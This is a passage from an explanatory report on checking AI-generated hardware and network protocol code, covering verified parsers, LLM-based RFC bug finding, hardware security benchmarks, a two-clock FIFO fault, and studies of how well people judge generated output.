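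The success on all 20 formats therefore depends on those corrections, and at least one looks wrong. The researchers list "Window fields must not be zero" among the TCP rules that Wireshark fails to enforce. But a TCP receiver sets the window field to zero when it has no room for more data. If the final description includes this rule, EverParse would generate a parser that provably rejects valid packets.

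Experts made mistakes too. 3DGen exposed errors in three of the seven descriptions that EverParse's developers had written by hand. In two other cases, 3DGen's description agreed with Wireshark but lacked a rule that the handwritten one contained.

Later work extends the approach to harder formats. Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *VUPER*, generate proven parsers for the compact encoding that 5G phones use, in which a number from 1 to 8 takes only three bits. A strict proof of this kind usually requires two equations, where *a* is a message and *b* is a string of bits that the parser accepts:

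parse(encode(*a*)) = *a*  
encode(parse(*b*)) = *b*

Under the first equation, encoding a message and reading it back changes nothing. Under the second, each message has only one valid encoding, which rules out malformed variants. But an older phone has to skip fields that a newer standard added. If it encodes the message again, those fields are missing, so the second equation fails for a valid message. For messages with unknown fields, VUPER therefore proves only that the phone can encode the result again.

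The 5G standards already define their messages in a formal language, which VUPER's compiler takes as input. No one has to translate that part from prose, but the researchers did have to formalise the encoding rules. They then checked 11 other parsers, four of them commercial, against the proven one and found 20 types of inconsistency. Some allowed attacks on two widely used 4G and 5G programs. VUPER's parsers are about four times slower than ordinary ones in C, so Zhou and colleagues intend them mainly as a reference for testing.

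Text protocols such as HTTP don't fit these tools directly. *Access Control as Verified Parse Constraints* (2026) puts a proven preprocessor in front of EverParse to handle HTTP.

AI agents can now do some of the proving. In *Vero* (2026), GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 each completed all 42 proofs in a set of modules from another verified-parser project. Somebody had already written the 42 specifications, so the agents didn't have to decide what the parsers should do.

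### Can a language model compare the code with the RFC?

A language model can read both the RFC and the program, so it can look for faults without a formal specification or a second implementation. *An LLM Agent for Functional Bug Detection in Network Protocols* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces such a tool, called RFCAudit or RFCScan. In this tool, Claude 3.5 Sonnet first summarises every function and file in a program. For each section of the RFC, it uses the summaries to find the relevant functions, requests more code if needed, and reports any mismatch. Finally, it reviews its reports and discards any that fail this review.

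Zheng and colleagues tried this on six protocols from two widely used projects, FRRouting and lwIP. One bug was in the code for Babel, a routing protocol. If a router loses all its usable routes to a destination but still has an unusable one stored, the RFC requires it to request an update from its neighbours. The code never checked for unusable routes, so the router could stay cut off from the destination without crashing or reporting an error.

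RFCAudit made 83 reports, and the researchers judged 68 of them (82%) correct. Many of these described the same fault, so they covered 47 different bugs. Developers had confirmed or accepted fixes for 20 bugs: all seven that the projects already knew about and 13 of the 40 new ones. The other 27 new bugs, including all 11 in lwIP, were still waiting for a decision.

Several of the bugs were missing features, such as code to handle a particular type of request. The Matrix developers found this kind of fault in Cloudflare's server, and a fuzzer would be unlikely to detect it.

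Simply asking a model to find mismatches produced far more false alarms. When the researchers gave GitHub Copilot one RFC section at a time, it made 538 reports with the same Claude model, and about 20% of a sample were correct. With GPT-4o, it made 1,315 reports, and about 11% of a sample were correct.

Nobody knows how many bugs the six programs contain, so we can't tell what share RFCAudit missed. It must have missed at least one, because Copilot with the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet found eight known bugs and RFCAudit found seven.

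Code can also be out of date because a later RFC changed the rules. In *Uncovering Gaps Between RFC Updates and TCP/IP Implementations*, Wu, Feng and colleagues (2025) checked for this in each of seven operating system versions, including Linux, Android and FreeBSD, using eight RFCs. Their tool works out what each new RFC changed and has a language model check only the related code.

Their percentages imply that 18 of the 56 combinations were real mismatches. GPT-4o found 15 of them and DeepSeek-R1 found 17, each with two false alarms. A smaller model, GPT-4o-mini, also found 17 when given the RFCs and the complete source code, but raised 28 false alarms.

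Most of the 15 mismatches are less worrying than they sound. Six are cases where a system doesn't support an optional authentication feature. Three more concern versions of Linux older than the RFC they supposedly violate. The remaining six include real weaknesses, such as missing protection against forged messages that close a connection.

One of GPT-4o's misses shows that a model can mistake a function with the right name for a correct implementation. RFC 6528 describes how to choose the first number of a TCP connection so that an attacker can't guess it. The calculation uses a secret key, which the system should replace from time to time. Android's code had such a function, and GPT-4o accepted it, but the code never replaced the key. It is debatable whether this is a violation, because Wu, Feng and colleagues call replacing the key mandatory in one place and recommended in another.

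These experiments used models that are now old, and there seems to be no comparable test of late-2026 models on code. The closest recent evidence comes from Dang and colleagues, who gave complete 5G standards to strong agents, including one running Claude Opus 5.0, and asked them to find gaps. Fewer than half of the findings held up on inspection. In about a third, the agent had reported a fault where the standard deliberately leaves a choice to the programmer.

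## Can a design meet its specification and still be insecure?

Yes, because most specifications describe only what a design should do when people use it properly. A functional test checks that a given input produces the required output. Security also requires that certain things never happen, whatever the input, such as a secret key reaching an output. A tester who has only the functional specification may not think to look for such failures.

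Rare faults also matter more. Random tests are very unlikely to hit a fault that appears on only one value of a 32-bit input, but an attacker who has read the design can send that value on the first try.

### A locked register with a second way in

Some chip settings, such as which memory is off limits, should stay fixed once the startup software has chosen them. Designers often store them in a write-once register, which locks after the first write. Chen, Shuai and colleagues (2026), in *HardSecBench*, show a model-written register of this kind. Its lock stops ordinary writes but not writes that arrive by direct memory access (DMA), a route that bypasses the processor. A simplified version might look like this:

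```verilog
always_ff @(posedge clk)
  if (rst) begin
    cfg    <= 0;
    locked <= 0;
  end else if (cpu_write && !locked) begin
    cfg    <= cpu_data;
    locked <= 1;
  end else if (dma_write)
    cfg    <= dma_data;
```

Each test below starts with a reset:

| Test | Required value | Actual value |
|---|---|---|
| Processor writes 5 | 5 | 5 |
| DMA writes 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Processor writes 5, then 9 | 5 | 5 |
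| Processor writes 5, then DMA writes 9 | 5 | 9 |

The first three tests run every line and take every branch, and they all pass. Only the last one reveals the fault.

The missing requirement is that the setting must not change while the lock is on:

```systemverilog
assert property (@(posedge clk)
  (!rst && locked) |=> $stable(cfg));
```

If `locked` is 1 and there is no reset, `cfg` must have the same value at the next tick. Property checking would find the sequence in the table's last row. Adding `&& !locked` to the DMA condition fixes the fault.

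The assertion doesn't mention DMA, so its author didn't need to know that the second route existed. They did have to know that the lock applies to every part of the chip and that only a reset may release it. MITRE, the US non-profit that maintains the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a catalogue of known types of weakness, gives an example in which a locked register deliberately accepts writes in debug mode. The assertion would fail on that design, and someone would have to decide whether the override is a useful feature or a security hole.

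The assertion also relies on `locked` being right. MITRE's *CWE-1224* shows a register that copies the lowest bit of the data into the lock. In the code above, that fault would look like this:

```verilog
locked <= cpu_data[0];
```

Writing 5 locks the register, but writing 4 doesn't. The assertion still passes, because it applies only when `locked` is 1. Catching this fault takes another assertion:

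```systemverilog
assert property (@(posedge clk)
  (!rst && cpu_write) |=> locked);
```

A design that satisfies both assertions can still be insecure. If an untrusted program writes to the register before the startup software does, the lock protects the attacker's value. Ruling this out requires knowing which software runs first, which the Verilog doesn't specify.

Second routes like this one also exist in real products. MITRE's *CWE-1299* lists a chip that blocked access to its flash memory over one internal connection but left it reachable over another. In February, Intel (2026) published a high-severity advisory about the same type of missing protection in QuickAssist, its accelerator for encryption and compression. Intel responded with microcode updates, so not every hardware weakness requires a new chip.

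Sometimes the standard itself is flawed. GCVE's *CWE-1224* page lists a weakness that Western Digital found in the standard for UFS, a type of flash storage. A system could be vulnerable because its startup code implements a feature of that standard.

### The 2024 study of 60,000 designs

In an early large study, Gadde, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *All Artificial, Less Intelligence*, wrote 30 prompts and ran each 500 times on four models: GPT-3.5 Turbo, Text-Davinci-003, Perplexity AI and LLaMA. They then used a formal tool to check the 60,000 SystemVerilog designs for ten types of weakness:

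- reserved bits or addresses that still work
- write-once registers that untrusted software can set first
- circuits that compare a secret step by step
- circuits that don't handle bits flipping because of radiation
- debug modes that bypass a lock
- access checks that come after the access
- unprotected second routes to a protected register
- wrong connections between a block and the rest of the chip
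- requests that don't identify their sender
- keys that stay in registers when debug mode starts

Gadde and colleagues report that at least 60% of the designs were vulnerable. That figure seems to exclude designs that didn't compile, since their detailed results imply that only about 13.5% of all 60,000 designs both compiled and passed.

Some verdicts may also be wrong. One prompt asked for two registers, with the second "treated as reserved". The published assertion requires the output to be 0 one tick after any access to the reserved address. But in the design Gadde and colleagues present as correct, writing to that address leaves the output unchanged. If the previous read returned 5, the output stays at 5 and the assertion fails. They report that this design passed, so the published version may be incomplete.

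All four models are now obsolete, so the 60% says little about current ones.

### HardSecBench

HardSecBench, from January 2026, has 924 tasks covering 76 CWE entries. Of the tasks, 599 are in Verilog and 325 are in C for firmware, the software that controls a device's hardware. For each task, a language model wrote a list of functional requirements and a list of security requirements. Separate agents then wrote a secure reference design and the tests without seeing each other's work. When the design and tests conflicted, another agent decided whether the requirements, the design or the tests needed correcting.

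The tested models received only the functional requirements. The table shows the percentage of requirements that each of five of the 18 models met in a single attempt and then after up to five rounds of feedback on functional faults.

| Model | Functional, one attempt | Security, one attempt | Functional, after feedback | Security, after feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 93.9 | 42.5 | 97.7 | 46.1 |
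| GPT-5.1 | 91.7 | 40.0 | 97.3 | 45.8 |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 91.7 | 37.5 | 97.1 | 42.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 85.3 | 32.1 | 97.0 | 42.4 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 73.7 | 28.1 | 95.9 | 39.6 |

Across all 18 models, single-attempt scores ranged from 74% to 94% for function and from 28% to 43% for security. Each score is the share of requirements met. One missing protection can be enough for an attack, and the share of designs with every required protection is probably lower than the security scores.

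After feedback, every model met between 37% and 46% of the security requirements, including models that write Verilog poorly. Better coding skills therefore made little difference to how many requirements a model met when nobody mentioned security.

Making several attempts didn't help much either. GPT-5.1 met 45.8% of the security requirements in one attempt, and 53.9% when a requirement counted as met if any of five attempts met it. The models tended to leave out the same protections each time, so comparing several designs from one model often wouldn't reveal what was missing.

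The tests caught an average of 70.2% of deliberately inserted faults, so some insecure designs probably passed. Gemini 3 Pro got the best single-attempt scores, but it also powered the agents that built the benchmark, which may have helped it. Experts checked a random sample of 100 tasks and found them largely sound.

Chen, Shuai and colleagues also tried adding a general security reminder to the prompt, and then naming specific types of weakness. Both helped several of the commercial models, and naming the weaknesses helped more. Smaller open models improved little. The commercial models could evidently add some protections that they had left out when the prompt didn't mention security.

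### What happens when the prompt mentions security?

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Unsaid, Unsafe?*, measured this on newer models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and DeepSeek V4 Pro. They took 98 modules from real open-source chips and asked for each in four hardware languages, which makes 392 tasks. The descriptions left out the security requirements. The table gives the average percentage of designs that passed, over five models:

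| Method | Functional tests | Security tests | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description only | 76.3 | 23.3 | 19.0 |
| Model writes a security analysis first | 63.4 | 54.2 | 45.6 |
| Prompt names the relevant weakness | 60.1 | 59.4 | 50.2 |
| RTL-Obliger | 71.9 | 69.5 | 61.6 |

Some of the designs that the models wrote from the description alone passed the security tests but didn't work, much as the counter that never counts satisfied its assertion.

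A model's own analysis alone achieved about 85% of the improvement in the last column, and a beginner can ask for one without knowing any hardware weaknesses. Yang and colleagues stress, however, that it can't replace telling the model the weakness. The analysis also caused more functional failures, perhaps because the added protections interfered with required behaviour. The models ran with their reasoning modes switched off, so a model that reasons by default might gain less from being asked for an analysis.

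RTL-Obliger, the researchers' own system, has a language model list the registers and operations in a description. It then applies fixed rules to find missing protections. For example, if an encryption circuit stores a key, the rules check whether the description requires clearing the key at the end. The model first writes a working design, then changes it to add the missing protections. This avoids most of the functional failures. But the rules cover the same five families of weakness as the benchmark, so the system may do worse on others.

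Ordinary testing and repair didn't make most designs secure. With DeepSeek V4 Pro, the MAGE agents described earlier passed the functional tests on 71.9% of tasks, but passed both the functional and security tests on only 7.9%. Adding an agent that writes security tests raised the combined pass rate to 24.2%, while RTL-Obliger reached 58.7% in a comparable run.

Chip projects often record security requirements separately from the functional description. Yang and colleagues counted 283 protections in the configuration files of 28 OpenTitan blocks, and none appeared only in the functional description. They conclude that a model given only that description would miss most of these protections. The count doesn't fully support this conclusion, because the description could also mention some of them.

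Insecure code isn't always an accident either, since someone can tamper with the data that models learn from.

### Right answers that leak a secret

A circuit can also reveal a secret through the time it takes to answer. Suppose a lock compares a four-digit PIN with a guess, one digit per clock tick, and stops at the first wrong digit. If the PIN is 4719, the guess 0000 fails after one tick and 4000 after two. An attacker who measures the delay can work out the PIN one digit at a time, in at most 40 guesses instead of up to 10,000. The circuit never accepts a wrong PIN, so it passes every test that checks only its answers. Checking all four digits before answering removes the leak.

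An ordinary assertion describes a single run, but this leak is a difference between runs. Information-flow checking looks for such differences. One method gives two copies of the circuit the same guess but different stored PINs, and uses a solver to look for a case where they finish at different ticks. For the guess 4000, a copy with the PIN 4719 takes two ticks and a copy with 5719 takes one. The user has to say which outputs may depend on the secret, because whether the lock opens must depend on the PIN but the delay should not.

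*Granite* (2026), which presents a method for verifying processors, points out that the usual methods for proving functional correctness aren't enough to show that secrets stay secret. A specification that allows any delay also allows one that depends on a secret. BEHAVE's grader, which ignores delays, would therefore accept the leaky PIN checker. In *Granite*, each module's specification also states which inputs may affect the module's timing.

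Secrets can also leak through a chip's power use, which ordinary RTL doesn't describe. MITRE's *2025 Most Important Hardware Weaknesses* (2025) lists such physical leaks among its 11 entries, along with debug modes that override locks and secrets that remain in memory when another program reuses it.

### A server that never checks who is speaking

Network code can have the same problem. Suppose the shop till and server from the section on network code share a secret key. Each message carries a tag computed from the key and the message's contents, so only someone with the key can produce a valid tag. A generated server might put correct tags on its replies but never check the tags it receives.

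An interoperability run with a real till would work perfectly, because the till always sends valid tags. But anyone who can reach the server could record false sales using a tag of all zeros. A fuzzer that looks for crashes wouldn't notice. The missing check is short:

```python
expected = make_tag(self.key, msg.body)
if not hmac.compare_digest(msg.tag, expected):
    return
```

A tester can find the fault by changing one byte of a valid tag and checking whether the server rejects the message. Dora and colleagues (2025) found critical weaknesses in how website code written by five chatbots, including ChatGPT and Claude, handled authentication and login sessions.

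The obvious comparison, `msg.tag != expected`, may stop at the first wrong byte and so leak information, as the PIN checker does. Python provides `compare_digest` to avoid this. The tag must also cover the connection and message numbers. Otherwise, an attacker could copy a valid `ADD` message, give it the next number, and have the server count the same sale again.

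## How much expertise does the person judging the output need?

Judging generated code involves several tasks, and some take far more expertise than others. Anyone can expose the shop server's missing check by altering one byte of a message, with no knowledge of cryptography, but someone who has never heard of forged messages probably won't think to try it.

### Five tasks

In the table, a software engineer is someone who programs for a living but has never designed a circuit or implemented a protocol. A specialist has done one of these.

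| Task | Layperson | Software engineer | Specialist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running the tools | Can use a setup that somebody else prepared | Can install and automate free tools | Can also set clocks, resets and assumptions correctly |
| Reading a counterexample | Can judge it if the values have an everyday meaning | Can trace it to a line of code, but may misread clocked logic | Can tell a fault in the design from a wrong assumption |
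| Stating requirements | Can give the purpose and some examples | Can add limits, errors and unusual inputs | Can add timing, reset and protocol rules |
| Knowing which checks apply | Can follow a list | Knows ordinary tests and fuzzing | Knows most of the checks for the field |
| Deciding that enough has been checked | Can decide when a failure would be harmless | Can also judge how thorough ordinary tests are | Can estimate the remaining risk, but may be wrong |

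The studies of novices described below give the first row some direct support. The other rows are inferred from the faults and tools in earlier sections, because no study seems to have tested the whole division.

Running a tool is easy, but configuring it can take expertise. As described earlier, a formal tool may start a correct counter at 13 unless the user tells it to begin with a reset. A layperson would blame the design for the resulting failure.

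A person can judge some counterexamples without any hardware knowledge. The solver's input for the air-quality module was 254, 255 and 251, and anyone can see that 251 is the smallest. A trace of a restarting TCP endpoint is harder to judge.

A layperson may know requirements that the specialist doesn't. For example, the saw's owner knows that the edge detector controls a saw, but a specialist can't tell that from the Verilog.

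Knowing which checks apply is probably the hardest task for a non-expert, because a missing check produces no error message. The user who forgot the smaller address blocks in the route filter could forget them again in the query that tests it.

How much checking is enough depends partly on how serious a failure would be. A hobbyist can accept a small risk that an FPGA will blink the wrong light, but a company about to pay for masks needs to estimate what its tests could have missed. Even specialists often get that estimate wrong, as the low rate of first-silicon success shows.

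### A buffer between two clocks

Suppose a camera produces values on one clock and a processor reads them on another. A user with no hardware background asks a model for a first-in, first-out buffer (FIFO) between the two. The buffer should hold eight values and report how many are waiting, because the processor reads four at a time.

The FIFO needs a write pointer to count the values that have gone in and a read pointer to count those that have come out. Three bits are enough to number eight places, but ZipCPU's *Crossing clock domains with an Asynchronous FIFO* (2018), an article on a hardware designer's blog, uses a fourth to distinguish a full buffer from an empty one. The pointers then differ by 8 when the buffer is full and by 0 when it is empty.

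The reading side has to know the write pointer, which changes on the camera's clock. The model writes:

```verilog
always_ff @(posedge read_clk) begin
  meta <= write_ptr;
  seen <= meta;
end
assign waiting = seen - read_ptr;
```

This is the two-register fix from the section on wrong hardware code, applied to all four bits. The user simulates the design with thousands of values at several combinations of clock speeds, and every value comes out in the right order.

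The circuit is still wrong, because the remedy works only for single bits. When the write pointer goes from 7 (`0111`) to 8 (`1000`), `meta` may store any mix of old and new bits, and so any of the 16 possible values. The second register can't ensure that all four bits come from the same pointer value.

Suppose the processor has already read seven values, so the read pointer is 7 and one new value has just arrived:

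| Bits that `meta` stores | Stored value | Values reported as waiting | Values really waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| All old | `0111` | 0 | 1 |
| All new | `1000` | 1 | 1 |
| First bit new, the rest old | `1111` | 8 | 1 |

In the last case, the processor starts to read four values. It gets one new value and three that it has already read or that were never valid. The reported number is right again one tick later, so the fault leaves very little trace. ZipCPU warns that a design with this kind of problem might work 95% of the time on real hardware and produce incomprehensible results the rest of the time.

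The usual solution is to send the pointer in Gray code, a way of numbering in which only one bit changes at each step. To convert a binary number, the circuit shifts it right by one place and combines the result with the original using XOR:

| Count | Binary | Shifted right | Gray code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | `0111` | `0011` | `0100` |
| 8 | `1000` | `0100` | `1100` |

Only the first bit differs between `0100` and `1100`, so the reading side gets either 7 or 8, never a mixture. *Practical Timing Closure in FPGA and ASIC Designs* (2025) points out that this side still needs the two registers, because that one bit can change just as the reading side samples it.

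The pointer may be slightly out of date when it arrives, but any error is on the safe side. *Bisynchronous FIFOs and the FITO Category Mistake* (2026) explains that the copy is always equal to the true pointer or behind it. The reading side may therefore undercount the waiting values, but it never overcounts them. The writing side may likewise overestimate how full the buffer is, which delays a write but doesn't overwrite anything.

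### Which checks reveal the fault?

Most of the checks covered so far would pass the binary version:

| Check | Result for the binary pointer |
|---|---|
| Ordinary simulation, with any coverage | Passes |
| Proof that `waiting` never exceeds the true number | Passes (inference) |
| Equivalence check against a Gray-code version | Passes if the delays match (inference) |
| Free clock-crossing checker from Berkeley Lab | Reports no error (inference) |
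| Assertion that at most one bit of the pointer changes | Fails |
| Simulation or proof with random delays on each bit | Can fail, if an assertion checks `waiting` |

An ordinary RTL simulator changes all four bits at the same instant, so `meta` always stores a complete old value or a complete new one.

A formal tool normally makes the same simplification, even if it tries every combination of clock speeds. Comparing several generated answers won't help either, since a binary version and a Gray-code version can behave identically in the tool.

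A checker's name can also create false confidence. Berkeley Lab's *cdc_snitch Documentation* describes a free program that uses Yosys to find signals passing between clocks. The program marks a register "BAD" if its input mixes signals from another clock with other logic. In the faulty FIFO, each bit goes straight from one register to another, so the program would list the four crossings without marking them bad. Berkeley Lab says the program can't tell whether a crossing is properly designed. In the documentation's example, the program lists 1,105 registers without marking them bad, and a beginner would have little chance of finding four wrong ones among them.

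If the model tries to fix the fault by computing the Gray code with XOR gates and sending the result directly to the other clock domain, the same program marks the registers as "BAD". The warning is correct, because the gates can briefly output a wrong value while their inputs change. The sending side has to store the Gray code in a register first. A beginner who relies only on this program might therefore prefer the original binary version, which produces no warning.

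An assertion about the pointer itself does reveal the fault:

```systemverilog
assert property (@(posedge write_clk)
  !write_rst |=> $onehot0(write_ptr ^ $past(write_ptr)));
```

The XOR marks every bit that differs from its previous value, and `$onehot0` requires at most one such bit. A solver needs only two writes to violate the assertion, because going from 1 to 2 changes the binary pointer from `0001` to `0010`, which flips two bits. A corrected design may still have a binary pointer on the writing side, so the assertion has to check the Gray-code pointer.

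Adding random delays is a more general method. *Pragmatic Formal Verification Methodology for Clock Domain Crossing (CDC)* (Kumar, Khan and Mittra, 2024) starts with a design whose assertions all pass, then uses a tool to let signals that cross between clocks arrive early or late, as they might on a chip. Any assertion that then fails must do so because of a crossing. The method requires commercial software and careful setup, because the tool may miss a real fault if, for example, an engineer wrongly specifies that a signal never changes.

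### How could the user find out that these checks exist?

The clue is the module's two clock inputs, which are visible in the code. Someone who searches for "FIFO with two clocks" will soon find the term "clock domain crossing" and, through it, several free explanations. *Static Sign-Off* (Mony, 2021), a set of university lecture slides, lists both checks that work here: a proof that only one bit changes, and random delays in simulation.

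The user could also ask a model which faults in this design a simulator can't show. A current model will probably mention the two clocks, since many textbooks cover the problem, but no study covered here measures how often models do this. It is safer to ask specifically for a list of all signals that pass between the clocks, with an explanation of how each multi-bit signal stays consistent.

All of this depends on realising that having two clocks is unusual. Clocking faults are also costly for professionals, and were the third most common cause of respins in an industry survey that Kumar and colleagues cite.

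A list of checks may be incomplete even when a specialist wrote it. ZipCPU's designer proved that one of these FIFOs could never overflow or run empty unnoticed. Other engineers later suggested also checking that any two values written one after the other come out in the same order. A different FIFO of his failed that check because it overwrote stored data whenever somebody wrote to it while it was full.

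### Novices who designed chips

In *From RTL to Prompt Coding* (Krupp, Venn and Wehn, 2026), 18 German high-school students designed chips with a language model. Three had heard of chip design before, and four had some programming experience. The students worked in eight groups for 75 minutes after a 15-minute introduction. Each group described a picture or animation to the model, pasted the model's Verilog into a web page that simulated it, and looked at the resulting image.

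All eight designs passed the simulation and became complete chip layouts. Their code ranged from 41 lines for a blue square to 126 lines for a unicorn catching a carrot.

This shows that beginners can run the tools and can judge a design whose output they can see. For example, a student who asked for a cat can tell whether the screen shows one. The researchers had also done much of the difficult work beforehand by supplying a tested circuit for the screen's timing, fixing the names of the inputs and outputs, and giving the model example designs.

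The students still needed help with faults that weren't visible on the screen. A design that displayed a tree with falling leaves passed every simulation but contained Verilog that the synthesis tool couldn't turn into gates. The tool reported the errors, and the model fixed them after several rounds. Two other designs were too large for the space allotted to them on the chip. The model's advice wasn't enough to fix this, so an instructor had to help.

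*From Prompts to Silicon* (Mirfasihi, Dharavath and colleagues, 2026) describes a student competition in which 108 teams each added a component to a small processor. Of the 604 participants, 415 had never used Verilog and another 150 called themselves beginners. The teams used language models to write the hardware code (RTL) and had to pass four stages over about four months: working code with tests, timing, security, and physical layout.

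Only 22 teams, with 74 members, finished. The organisers recorded 39 participants with more than beginner-level experience, so at least 35 of the 74 finishers had started as beginners or with no experience. But every finishing team could have had a more experienced member, so these numbers don't show that a team of beginners can finish without one.

The 86 teams that dropped out don't show the opposite either, because students leave competitions for many reasons and Mirfasihi and colleagues had no comparison group without language models. The teams also had mentors, templates and graders.

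The two winning designs, one of them an encryption circuit, passed the final layout checks with no violations and went to a factory. Those checks confirm that the factory can print the layout and that the layout matches the netlist, but they don't test whether the netlist encrypts correctly. Mentors and professional engineers finished another nine designs for the same chip.

### How well do people judge generated work?

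Neither project tested whether the students could recognise a faulty design. No one seems to have published an experiment that counted how many faults beginners caught, with AI help, in a mixture of correct and faulty RTL. The available evidence comes from neighbouring fields.

A student quoted in *AI-assisted Learning for Electronic Engineering Courses in High Education* (2023) complained that only people who understand chip design can spot ChatGPT's mistakes, and that those people might not need it. The second claim goes too far, because checking an answer can be much easier than producing one. There is some evidence for the first, even among people who know the programming language.

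Kaufman and Murali (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, showed generated assertions to 86 Python programmers. The programmers judged 74% of the correct assertions accurately, but only 49% of the incorrect ones. They were about equally confident in both cases.

Suppose a model writes 100 assertions, of which 80 are correct, and a programmer with these success rates accepts or rejects each one:

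| | Accepts | Rejects |
|---|---|---|
| 80 correct assertions | 59 | 21 |
| 20 incorrect assertions | 10 | 10 |

After the review, about 15% of the accepted assertions are wrong, compared with 20% of all assertions before it, but two thirds of the rejected assertions were correct.

These participants could read Python. SystemVerilog assertions add clocks, delays and resets, so a Python programmer would probably do worse on them. The experiment doesn't show how much worse, or how a hardware specialist would do.

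People's confidence seems to be a poor guide to how carefully they have checked. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026) collected scientists' accounts of using generated code. The most common check, reported in 52.8% of the accounts, was running the code. The scientists' confidence in their own evaluation was not reliably related to the checks they reported, and was more closely related to how much they trusted the tool and themselves. Less experienced programmers, who are the least able to find faults, rated the tool's ability above their own, so they may also be the least inclined to check its code.

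According to earlier research reviewed in *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code* (2025), explanations can help people with little programming experience understand and repair code, especially if they avoid jargon and show what happens when the code runs. But explanations also make people rely more on an AI's advice, even when the explanations are wrong.

For networks, the best evidence comes from a trade show in Tokyo. Nakamura and Eguchi (2026), in *How Helpful is LLM Assistance in Network Operations?*, gave 105 engineers a chatbot based on GPT-4.1 while they built and ran a network of about 700 devices. The chatbot could read the design documents and run commands on routers, but it couldn't change their settings. The engineers could mark an answer as helpful or faulty:

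| Group | Engineers | Rated answers | Positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts who led the project | 27 | 125 | 71.2% |
| Junior engineers | 41 | 232 | 69.8% |
| Manufacturers' specialists | 37 | 32 | 43.8% |

Nakamura and Eguchi suggest that the manufacturers' specialists gave these ratings because they had received only written instructions and asked for things the chatbot couldn't do. This explanation is simpler than the idea that the specialists noticed mistakes in answers about their own products. With 32 ratings, the true rate could also be anywhere from about 28% to 61%.

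The near tie between experts and juniors doesn't show that they were equally good at finding errors. The two groups asked different questions, and juniors mostly wanted explanations and help with configurations. Engineers rated only 9.7% of all answers, and nobody checked whether an answer marked as helpful was correct. Some of the faulty answers would have fooled a newcomer. One gave a Cisco router configuration for the wrong operating system and in the wrong format, and another listed support tickets that didn't exist.

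### Eight rewritten files

In *Why Your LLM-Generated Testbench Compiles But Doesn’t Verify* (2026), an article on the trade site SemiWiki, Vikash Kumar shows what it can take to repair generated tests. Kumar, a verification architect at the chip designer Arm, describes a testbench that a commercial model wrote for a bridge between two standard on-chip buses.

After an automatic loop fixed 37 compiler errors, all of the testbench's roughly 25 files compiled. But the testbench still didn't work, and experts had to completely rewrite eight of the files because of faults the compiler hadn't reported.

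Kumar describes three of the faults:

- The part that should have answered requests drove the requester's signals instead, so it never answered.
- The testbench sent each piece of data together with its address, although the bus requires the data one tick later. Every transfer therefore carried the wrong data.
- One part waited for a reply that another part never sent, so the simulation hung at the first transfer.

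A layperson could notice the third fault, because the simulation never finishes. Anyone who read the log could also see that the testbench had made zero checks. But they would need to know how the bus works to recognise the one-tick error.

The repaired testbench found a real fault in the bridge after only 30 random transfers. The bridge had received five requests but sent six, because it cleared a signal one tick too late and repeated an old request. Anyone can see that five requests shouldn't become six, but it took expertise to build a test that could show this.

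This is a single case from the trade press, with one design and one unnamed model, so it can't support Kumar's broader claim that compiling is nearly uncorrelated with working. Judging by the DVBench results, models have probably improved since March 2026.

### Is it enough to review a short specification?

Some researchers hope that proof will make most of this expertise unnecessary. If a tool can prove that a design meets its specification, the reviewer only has to read the specification, which can be much shorter than the design.

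Li and colleagues make the strongest case for this. Their system relies on engineers to review short Dafny contracts, and the proofs take only 4% of its running time with one model and 13% with another.

The system can also help find gaps in the description. Li and colleagues had the model list every behaviour that the contract left open and then produce five deliberately varied designs. For each ambiguous benchmark task, at least two of the five designs behaved differently from each other. The user then has a specific question to answer and doesn't have to think of it first.

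Lahiri similarly argues that in software, a single well-chosen rule about a data structure can replace hundreds of rules about individual functions, which makes a review practical. For the FIFO, such a rule might be that the number of stored values is always between 0 and 8. In *SpecSyn* (2026), 17 graduate students trained in a specification language rated generated specifications about as highly as the reference versions.

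The opposing view is that the expert's main work is writing and judging the specification. *A Survey on LLM-Integrated Hardware Design Verification*, by Zheng, Imperial and colleagues, describes how an engineer writes good assertions. The engineer collects requirements from prose, tables and timing diagrams, decides which behaviours need checking, matches them to signals, and states exactly when each should happen.

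Kumar argues that the best investment is a more formal specification, not a more capable model, which fits both views. For the one-tick error, he suggests a field that states the delay as a number, `HWDATA_phase_offset: 1`, so the model can't misread a prose description. But even with such a short field, a person who doesn't know the bus can't tell whether the number should be 0 or 1.

The two-clock FIFO is a hard case for the first view. Its contract could require that values leave in the order they arrived, that none disappear, and that the reported number never exceeds the true one. A layperson could rightly approve these rules. But Li and colleagues acknowledge that their system can't handle several clocks, so somebody has to split the design into parts with one clock each. The system could then prove both halves correct and miss a fault in the connection between them. A better feature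 list wouldn't help here either, even though agents with better lists tended to do better in DVBench.

The main disagreement is whether people notice a mistake more easily in a short specification than in a long design, and the evidence is mixed. A short text is quicker to read, but the Python programmers did no better than chance on incorrect assertions, which are short specifications. The favourable ratings in *SpecSyn* are opinions and don't show that the students would have caught an error.

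People seem to do better with concrete examples. In the TiCoder trial from the first section, developers judged code much more accurately when they could approve or reject specific outputs. So the first view is most convincing for tasks such as sorting a list or computing an average, where an ordinary user knows the right answer, and least convincing for buses, protocols and clocks, where the user would have to look it up. Nobody seems to have published a direct test for hardware. Such a test would show the same reviewers the same misreading as RTL, as a contract and as worked examples, and count how often they noticed it in each form.

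Reusing a circuit that someone else has already proved or tested also reduces the expertise needed, because the beginner doesn't have to judge a new specification. ZipCPU points out that proving the two-clock FIFO took a lot of work but only had to be done once, and the code and proof are public. The high-school students also benefited from a screen-timing circuit that somebody else had tested. A beginner can ask the model to use an established FIFO instead of writing a new one, then check that the file matches the published version and that both clocks are connected to the right inputs. Comparing the files takes no hardware knowledge, but the beginner still has to know that a two-clock buffer is worth taking from a library.
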